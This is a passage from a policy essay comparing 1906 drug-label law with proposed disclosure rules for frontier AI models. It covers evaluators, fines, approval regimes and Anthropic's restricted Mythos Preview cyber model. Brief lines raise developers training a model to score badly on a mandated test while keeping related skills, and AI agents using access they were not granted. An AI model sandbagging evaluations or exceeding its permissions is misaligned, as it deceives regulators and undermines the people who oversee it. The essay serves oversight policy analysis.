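| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department | Models, by voluntary agreement | Can't compel access or stop a release | Results may stay private |
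| EU AI Office | Documents on request; can demand access to a model to evaluate it | The Commission can require fixes, restrict a model or withdraw it, and impose fines | Much of what it receives is confidential |
| Private evaluators | Whatever the developer grants | None | Short tests; possible conflicts of interest |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Yearly audits that large developers must commission | The law makes the audit compulsory | The public sees a redacted report |

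Of these, only the EU AI Office has something like the old inspector's right to a sample. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does not, though other parts of the US government can act more forcefully, as the White House did when it used export controls against Fable and Mythos. An order against a hosted model can also do much more than a drug seizure could. Anthropic shut its models down for everyone after the controls were imposed, whereas a marshal who seized 93 packages of Antikamnia left the rest on sale.

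Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify", but so far the state's law, SB 53, relies more on trust than on verification. It gives state officials confidential summaries and incident reports, but no right to test models themselves. It also protects some employees who report serious dangers, and their reports may be the best way to learn what a company knew. The Carnegie report acknowledges that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation, and predicts that other governments will want assurance that developers have tested their models properly before release.

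In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that should help. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organizations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology called them a first step toward a system with more required audits. OpenAI welcomed the laws but said it would prefer that Congress require independent assessments nationally.

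The laws deal with a profession that is still working out its rules. Johnson (2026) explains in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them, which creates conflicts of interest. An evaluator who depends on a developer for access and future work has a reason to be lenient. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favor of standards for independent evaluators. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on whether evaluators should work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

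*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. It also recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally. A label could state which level of audit supports each entry, so readers don't give a two-week test the same weight as a year of full access.

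The Illinois audits will be compulsory, so auditors will have the access they need to answer at least some questions. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors check. If they mainly confirm that a company followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework could pass even if its model had a dangerous capability that no one had tested for.

### What a false or missing statement costs

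California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. New York allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

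For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of a year's sales, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. In the example of the skipped biology test, only the European fine would be large enough to make testing worthwhile. A large developer could treat a $1 million fine much as repeat offenders treated theirs in 1931, though it would probably worry more about the publicity than a seller of headache powders did. California could also count several violations in one case.

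### Disclosure or approval

All of these checks normally leave the decision to release a model with its developer. But Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering letting companies release advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff soon played this down, according to Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. The MONITOR Act in the Senate would also require approval before release.

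The newsletter Out of Control argues that caution can kill. The FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The newsletter cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It adds that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to registration, while AI models are often released and replaced in 10 to 15 months.

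Comparing years with months is misleading, because the 10 to 15 years for a drug include laboratory research and clinical trials as well as the agency's review. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three weeks, and customers waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one. The argument about delay is stronger for models that find flaws in software, because attackers may get a similar model elsewhere while defenders wait for permission.

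The newsletter also warns that large companies can survive legal bills and delays that would ruin a startup or a university laboratory. A revenue threshold like California's would spare most small developers, but it would miss a dangerous model built by one of them. The newsletter's third objection is that requiring government approval for a tool that produces speech is a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. Supporters of approval can answer that officials would examine a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking, not its opinions. Even so, approval would be harder to defend in court than a factual label.

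The Cato Institute expects an approval agency to favor the companies it regulates and to punish those that politicians dislike. That danger is real, and a labeling law doesn't remove it. In 1930 the Secretary of Agriculture reversed his department's policy and let manufacturers use corn sugar in food without declaring it, after bills to permit its freer use had repeatedly failed in Congress. But a bad decision about a label at least leaves the product on sale. Cato also prefers the FDA's procedures to the White House's improvised ones, because the FDA must decide on technical grounds, under rules that Congress set. It wants Congress to write a clear statute for AI that covers only significant risks and puts officials under oversight. Such a statute would answer part of Cato's objection to approval, but not its fear that the agency would come under the industry's influence.

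The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, admires the FDA for making drug information public. Drug companies have to do research and hand over large quantities of internal documents, and the agency publishes its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts theirs. Doctors, insurers and outside researchers can then act on it. AI Now also wants developers to show what good their systems do, since nobody can weigh risks against unmeasured benefits. But it concedes that makers of general-purpose systems seldom make claims specific enough to test. A disclosure law that required testing could produce much of this information without giving officials a veto.

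*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that last point. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto, and they argue that each strengthens the other. A company that needs permission tests more than it otherwise would, and it behaves well because it will need permission again for its next product. Companies are less reliable about tests that FDA requires after approval. By 2013, they had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies of drugs approved in 2008, presumably because the agency lost much of its leverage once the drugs were on sale.

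Carpenter and Ezell think approval is a poor fit for AI, at least for now. The FDA reviews a fixed molecule and looks for familiar harms, such as liver damage, in trials with many patients. A model can change after release, and nobody can assign reliable probabilities to its worst effects. Unlike a drug that fails its trials, an unreleased model could still do harm if someone stole it or misused it inside the company, so approval at release may come too late. Regulators would also struggle to monitor every laboratory. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI had no comparable oversight.

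Carpenter and Ezell don't regard any of this as permanent. The 1906 Act gave regulators no veto over ordinary drugs either, and approval became workable as pharmacology and statistics improved. Lighter rules for AI, such as reporting and testing requirements, could help regulators learn what a later approval system would need. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms might come before regulators have learned enough. Congress took 32 years to require approval for drugs, and did so only after the elixir deaths.

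## What disclosure changes for buyers, makers and misusers

Because a disclosure law doesn't let officials stop a sale, it can protect people only if readers act on the label or makers change their products because readers might act on it. The usual evidence that this happened after 1906 is a single statistic, that sales of patent medicines containing opiates fell by a third.

### The one-third estimate

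People who repeat the statistic generally credit *The American Disease*, a 1973 history of US drug laws by the psychiatrist David Musto. But in a later essay, *The History of Legislative Control Over Opium, Cocaine, and Their Derivatives*, Musto writes that, according to reports at the time, "the amount of these substances dropped from a third to a half" in response to public concern. By "these substances" he means morphine, cocaine, cannabis and chloral hydrate, so the figure isn't limited to opiates. His note cites one article, J. P. Street's "The Patent Medicine Situation", published in the American Journal of Public Health in 1917.

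If every maker had halved the morphine in its syrup and sold as many bottles as before, the amount of morphine would have fallen by half while sales stayed the same. That would show makers changing their formulas, whereas a fall in bottles sold would suggest that buyers were staying away. Musto's essay gives no starting year, no count of bottles and no comparison with medicines that contained none of the listed drugs, so we can't tell from the figure which of these happened.

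The date of Street's article is also a problem. In December 1914 Congress passed the Harrison Narcotic Act, which largely confined opiates and cocaine to registered sellers and doctors' patients. Any comparison that runs to the end of 1917 includes more than two years under that much stronger law. The estimate may be roughly right about what happened to these drugs, but it is weak evidence about the effect of labels.

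### A decline that began before the Act

Americans began to use less opium about a decade before the federal label appeared. According to Musto, using import records, consumption rose from about 12 grains a person in 1840 to 52 grains in the mid-1890s, then fell to about its 1880 level by 1914. These figures cover all opium, including what doctors prescribed, so they could hide a sharp fall in the use of opiate syrups after 1906. But they suggest that the labels did not start the overall decline.

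Several other efforts worked toward the same end. Collier's and Ladies' Home Journal attacked patent medicines both before and after the Act. New York's Board of Pharmacy required makers of cocaine powders to add a poison label, and North Dakota's label law took effect a year before the federal one. In 1909 Congress banned imports of opium for nonmedical use. Brecher (1972), in *The Consumers Union Report on Licit and Illicit Drugs*, reports a modest decline in opiate addiction between the 1890s and 1914. He credits the combination of the Act, the campaign for it, and efforts to persuade families to avoid opiate medicines. That seems fair, although he says later amendments introduced the duty to state quantities, when section 8 contained it from the start.

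*Use of Narcotics in the United States* reports that the official figure for opium consumption some years after the Harrison Act was about 7 grains a person, 87 percent below the peak. Musto warns that smuggling makes figures from this period less reliable, but the fall is so large that restricting the drugs probably reduced consumption much more than labeling them did.

A label can help people who keep using a product as well as those who give it up, though sales figures would not show the benefit to those who keep using it. Brecher writes that between 1906 and 1914, people who were already addicted could buy opiates under the protection of the food and drug law. After 1914, many had to use black-market drugs that sellers had adulterated or mislabeled.

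### The trade kept growing

The patent medicine business as a whole kept growing despite the labels. In 2009 dollars, Americans spent $12.69 a person on patent medicines in 1889, $26.07 in 1919 and $44.89 in 1939, according to *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures* (Troesken, 2010). Growth slowed after 1900, but these dates are too far apart to show whether the Act contributed. Opiate remedies could also have declined while others grew, since most patent medicines were mainly alcohol, sugar and vegetable matter.

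Troesken's explanation is that people who wanted a cure kept trying new products however many had failed. In his basic model, a buyer estimates the chance that the next medicine will work as 1/(*k* + *f*), where *k* is the buyer's medical knowledge (1 means complete ignorance) and *f* is the number of failures the buyer has seen. Someone with no medical knowledge who values a cure at $500 would pay up to $500 for the first bottle, $250 after one failure, $167 after two and $125 after three. The amount falls by less with each failure and never reaches zero.

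We can extend his example by assuming that a label doubles a buyer's knowledge, so that *k* = 2. A first-time buyer would then pay at most $250 instead of $500. But a buyer who had already seen 20 failures would pay up to $22.73 instead of $23.81, and a bottle cost far less than either. The model is about medicines that don't work, so we can't use it to infer how people reacted to poisons. It does offer a possible reason, though, why a list of ingredients might have had little effect on people desperate for a cure.

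### Soothing syrups

Soothing syrups are a hard case for any label because the buyer and the victim were different people. Firms sold syrups containing morphine, opium or heroin to stop babies from crying. The National Library of Medicine notes that the 1906 law required only that the label declare the narcotic and the dose, so a maker that printed both could go on selling. Swann counts these syrups among the few patent medicines that probably worked. An exhausted parent who knew what morphine was could read the label and still buy the syrup to get the baby to sleep.

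Newspapers, magazines and the American Medical Association campaigned against the syrups, and retail druggists pledged to stop selling them over the counter. According to the National Library of Medicine, the Harrison Act finally made the sale illegal, though the act exempted weak remedies, such as those with no more than a quarter of a grain of morphine per ounce. A maker could therefore stay on open sale by cutting the dose. Still, removing the stronger syrups from the open market took this law, eight years after the label rule.

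### Orangeine's formula

A disclosure can also fail because the reader doesn't understand it. The makers of Orangeine, a popular headache powder, voluntarily printed its formula before the 1906 Act and argued that it was therefore not a secret remedy. Adams replied that it was secret in practice, because the crucial word, "acetanilid", meant little or nothing to most of the public. In July 1905, an 18-year-old in Philadelphia took two of the powders, as the printed directions advised, and died within three hours. The coroner blamed kidney and heart disease, aggravated by acetanilid poisoning.

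Adams knew a young woman who took five or six Orangeine powders a day. She had switched from Koehler's powders after someone told her they were dangerous, but both brands contained acetanilid. She was willing to act on a warning, but she needed to know that the danger came from the ingredient.

Clear warnings sometimes failed too. A Chicago doctor found that a patient had taken six Orangeine powders in about eight hours and told her to stop. She answered that many of her friends used the powders and called them harmless. She died three days later. Another Chicago warning came from a drugstore that put up a sign calling patent medicines worthless and had its staff tell customers the same. Patent medicines still made up a third of its business, compared with about two-thirds at an average small store. The warnings may have had some effect, but this was a cut-rate store in a large city and probably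 had different customers anyway.

Section 8 would have added only the amount of acetanilid to Orangeine's label. Readers had to learn about the drug's possible effects from a doctor, a druggist or a magazine. Adams told Collier's readers that acetanilid could stop the heart, and from 1907 they could look for its name on the package. The label and the press were each more useful with the other, so it may be impossible to divide the credit between them.

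Britain had tried a plainer label in its Pharmacy Act of 1868, which required sellers to mark opium and certain other substances with the word "poison". Buyers could understand that without knowing any chemistry. Musto thinks the law discouraged consumption. But it also limited sales to registered pharmacists and exempted patent medicines, so the label may account for only part of that effect.

### Makers who changed their products

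A label can protect people who never read it if the maker removes an ingredient to avoid declaring it. The best-documented example is Antikamnia's switch from acetanilid to acetphenetidin, a close relative with dangers of its own. Adams reported that the older tablets were at least half acetanilid and that some analyses found as much as 68 percent, so the company had replaced the listed drug with a roughly similar quantity of the new one.

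Other makers changed only their claims. Before the Act, Liquozone, a supposed germ killer, faced bans in several places, and its owners had lawyers and scientists revise its advertising. Adams found that the new advertisements avoided specific falsehoods but that the product was as useless as before. The federal label also did not cause every reformulation. Coca-Cola had replaced cocaine with caffeine by 1903, three years before the Act.

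Modern food labels provide better evidence. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies comparing diets or products with and without labeling. Labels reduced people's calorie intake by 6.6 percent and their total fat intake by 10.6 percent. Makers cut artificial trans fat in their products by 64.3 percent and sodium by 8.9 percent.

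The trans fat result is striking, but it comes from only three studies, and the sodium result from four. Trans fat also drew bad publicity and local bans, so the labels may not explain the whole effect. Even so, the pattern makes sense, because makers could replace a single ingredient with a bad reputation without ruining the food. A drug maker could similarly replace the morphine in a cough syrup, as long as customers weren't buying the syrup for the morphine.

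### Removing a capability

An AI developer usually can't reformulate this way. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to attack software. The ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. A developer that trained away everything useful to an attacker would probably also make the model worse at the programming most of its customers want.

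Some hazards may be easier to separate from what customers want. Few customers need advice on growing a dangerous pathogen, so a developer could leave some virology out of the training data, or remove it with later training, and lose little business. But vaccine researchers use the same knowledge, and a determined user might restore it with further training. Developers have therefore mostly relied on safeguards, which leave the capability in the model's weights.

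A label could also encourage an AI version of the Antikamnia switch, in which a developer trains a model to score badly on the test named in the law but leaves closely related skills intact. Regulators could guard against this by testing those skills too.

Disclosure may have more effect on a model's habits. A developer that had to print how often its agents used access they had not been given could train them to stop and ask, which would probably make the agents more useful to most businesses. This case is closer to trans fat labeling, because the developer can remove what readers dislike and keep what they are paying for.

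### Who would use a capability label

The 1906 label was meant for the person buying the bottle, but system cards have a different readership. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, includes a table matching kinds of company report with the people who use them. The table marks a report "primary" for readers who use it widely and "relevant" for those who use it often but are not its main audience. It does not list ordinary consumers.

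| Reader | A decision the reader might face | What would help | Partnership on AI's rating of system cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers and developers | Whether to give an agent access to company systems | How often it exceeds its permissions | Primary |
| Insurers | Whether to cover a company, and at what price | Failure rates and past incidents | Primary |
| Regulators | Whether to investigate a developer or demand safeguards | Capability without safeguards | Primary |
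| Safety researchers | Which results to check | Test methods and the version tested | Primary |
| Investors | Whether to buy the developer's shares | Likely effects on revenue and legal liability | Relevant |
| Civil society groups | What to campaign for | Effects on people | Relevant |

(The decisions and the useful information are illustrations, and only the ratings come from the draft.)

The ratings are informed judgments, and Partnership on AI describes the table as a general analysis. There is very little direct evidence about who reads system cards or what they do afterward. The closest experiment used model cards, the shorter documents that accompany downloadable models. In *What's Documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues (2024) added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate association with more weekly downloads. People may have noticed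 the cards, or the cards may have made the models easier to find. The study doesn't show whether a hazard warning deters anyone.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that a company should start from the decision a reader has to make. They say a benchmark score may help a researcher or a customer but is unlikely to mean much to an investor or a policymaker. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which is a client of Allison-Hope.) Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, go further and would have companies report AI's effects on operations, customers and financial results instead of an "abstract AI capability". That would suit investors, but a warning about a new weapons capability has to come before there are any effects to report.

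Plain language would help nearly all of these readers. Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST*, which concerns documentation standards at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that transparency becomes "performative" when people can't interpret what a company discloses. Orangeine's formula was performative in this sense, as is a benchmark score with no human comparison.

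Even a well-informed business customer will mostly act on hazards to itself. A bank has good reason to avoid an agent that opens databases without permission. It has much less reason to avoid a model that could help a stranger make a pathogen, since the bank's own staff won't ask it to. Like the parent buying soothing syrup for a child, the bank is choosing a product whose risk falls on someone else. Pressure from buyers may therefore work quite well to improve how agents behave, but poorly to stop models from helping people make weapons.

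Insurers that expected to pay for the damage might pass some of that outside risk back to the companies by charging more for a hazardous model or insisting on tighter access. But policies have limits, and no ordinary policy would cover the damage from a pandemic. Disclosures about the worst hazards therefore have to be mainly for governments and the people who defend against attacks. The spring 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview shows how they used such a disclosure.

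### What Anthropic published in April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

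Anthropic disclosed a great deal about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that most people couldn't use. The 244-page model card was the company's first for a model it had not released commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In a technical post, Carlini and colleagues reported that the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

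The company withheld the details of nearly all the flaws because more than 99 percent were still unrepaired, and publishing the details would have shown attackers where to look. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and offered two partial substitutes.

The first was a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can work backward from the string to the document, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different string. Anthropic published the hashes of some of its reports on flaws and attacks, and promised to replace each one with a link to the document within 135 days of notifying the people responsible for the software. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had that exact document in April. Until then, a hash shows only that the company is committed to some document,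 which could be trivial or wrong.

The second was a check on a sample, in which security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases and were within one level in 98 percent. This gives outsiders a reason to take the larger count seriously without seeing the flaws, although they still have to trust contractors Anthropic paid.

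### How defenders, officials and critics responded

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a June 2 update, reported that about 50 partners using the model for defense had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was extending access to about 150 new organizations. In August, Anthropic started a $35 million fund for open-source security and made a successor model, Claude Mythos 5, available through its code scanner, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). By October, security professionals could apply for three levels of access.

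These numbers are large, but they are mostly evidence for giving defenders the model. A company that read the announcement but had no access learned that it should repair its software faster, which is useful, but not which parts to repair. Flaws must also be repaired once they are found, and by April the software's maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws that Anthropic had found.

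Some independent observers supported the restriction, including Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Others suspected Anthropic of exaggerating to attract attention, but later testing only partly supported this charge.

Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials, and within a month the White House was reportedly considering government approval for new models. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, attributes this partly to concern about Mythos and thinks officials drew the wrong lesson. He argues that Anthropic had found the problem in its own tests and dealt with it without a government mandate. He expects reputation, commercial incentives and lawsuits to make other companies do the same.

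Lyons is right that no law forced Anthropic to act. But one company's good conduct is weak evidence of how its competitors will behave, and a lawsuit comes after the harm. The episode also gives developers a reason to keep quiet, since a frank disclosure quickly led to talk of much heavier regulation. If only candid companies attract that attention, a legal duty to disclose would at least put all developers in the same position.

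### Details that help attackers

Drug labels posed almost no problem of this kind. A poisoner in 1907 could buy morphine from a druggist and did not need a cough syrup label to know what it did. A capability report can be more useful to a criminal, depending on how much it contains:

- A bare statement that a model can find unknown flaws in browsers tells attackers that such a tool exists. It may send some of them looking for one.
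- Scores for several models also tell them which one to try first, much as the scores tell an honest customer which to buy.
- The prompts, tools and extra training that produced the result could save attackers weeks of work.

The last of these conflicts with reporting standards such as STREAM, which call for developers to explain how testers brought out a model's abilities. A misuser would want the same explanation. The public version could name the general method and the time and staff it required, such as a week of extra training by two specialists, but leave out the prompts and data.

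The risk of disclosing a dangerous capability depends as much on who can use the model as on how much detail is disclosed. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview, attackers could not just open an account and use it. If the same statement had been about an open-weight model, they would have learned that they could download that capability for free. This is a good reason to warn defenders before releasing the weights, but not to keep the hazard secret, since capable attackers would probably discover it anyway and defenders need to know about it.

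Secrecy about software flaws can be temporary. Once people have repaired their software, a description of the old flaw does little harm and other researchers can learn from it. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous may stay dangerous for decades, because human bodies can't be patched like software. A rule that opened every confidential report after 135 days would therefore be reckless if it covered pathogens, though it would be sensible for browser flaws.

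### Public, confidential or both

Lawmakers could choose among three arrangements:

| | Full publication | Public summary with a confidential annex | Authorities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act on it | Everyone | Everyone on the main finding; officials and approved testers on the details | Officials, and anyone they choose to tell |
| What attackers gain | The finding and the method | The finding | Little, unless someone leaks it |
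| Who can check it | Any outsider with access to the model | Officials and approved testers | Officials |
| Main weakness | It can spread dangerous methods | The summary can be vague or misleading | Officials may do nothing |

Full publication lets anyone find mistakes, and customers don't have to rely on officials. It should be the normal rule for many entries, such as how often an agent exceeds its permissions, because they would give attackers very little. But publishing unrepaired flaws would have been disastrous in April 2026, when attackers could have read about thousands of them before anyone had fixed them.

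Disclosure only to the authorities protects dangerous details best, but it depends on officials having the time, skill and will to use them. New York City's Health Department did not publish its analyses of cocaine in catarrh powders, and Adams complained that a man who asked whether his wife's powder was harmful would have got no answer. An AI agency could just as easily fail to act on a report, particularly if it received many at once.

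A public summary with a confidential annex is usually the best of the three. The summary would contain the label's entries in words a business customer could understand. The annex would contain the prompts, the unrepaired flaws and any biological methods. California's redaction rule and the EU Code already allow something similar, but they let the developer put very little in the public part. Lawmakers would need to specify what the summary must contain and let developers move details into the annex only if those details would help someone cause harm.

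Someone outside the company also has to compare the summary with the annex. The summary might say a model gives "limited assistance" with pathogens while the annex shows that it guided a novice through every step. An official or approved tester with access to both could order a correction. Developers could also publish a hash of the annex with the summary, as Anthropic did with its reports, so that they couldn't quietly rewrite the annex after an accident.

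Defenders may need parts of the annex sooner than the public does. A browser maker should get the details of flaws in its browser immediately, and a company that sells synthetic DNA should hear how a model got around its screening. Neither needs the other's information. The regulator would have to decide in advance who receives which warnings, because in an emergency it might have only a few days before attackers found the same weaknesses.
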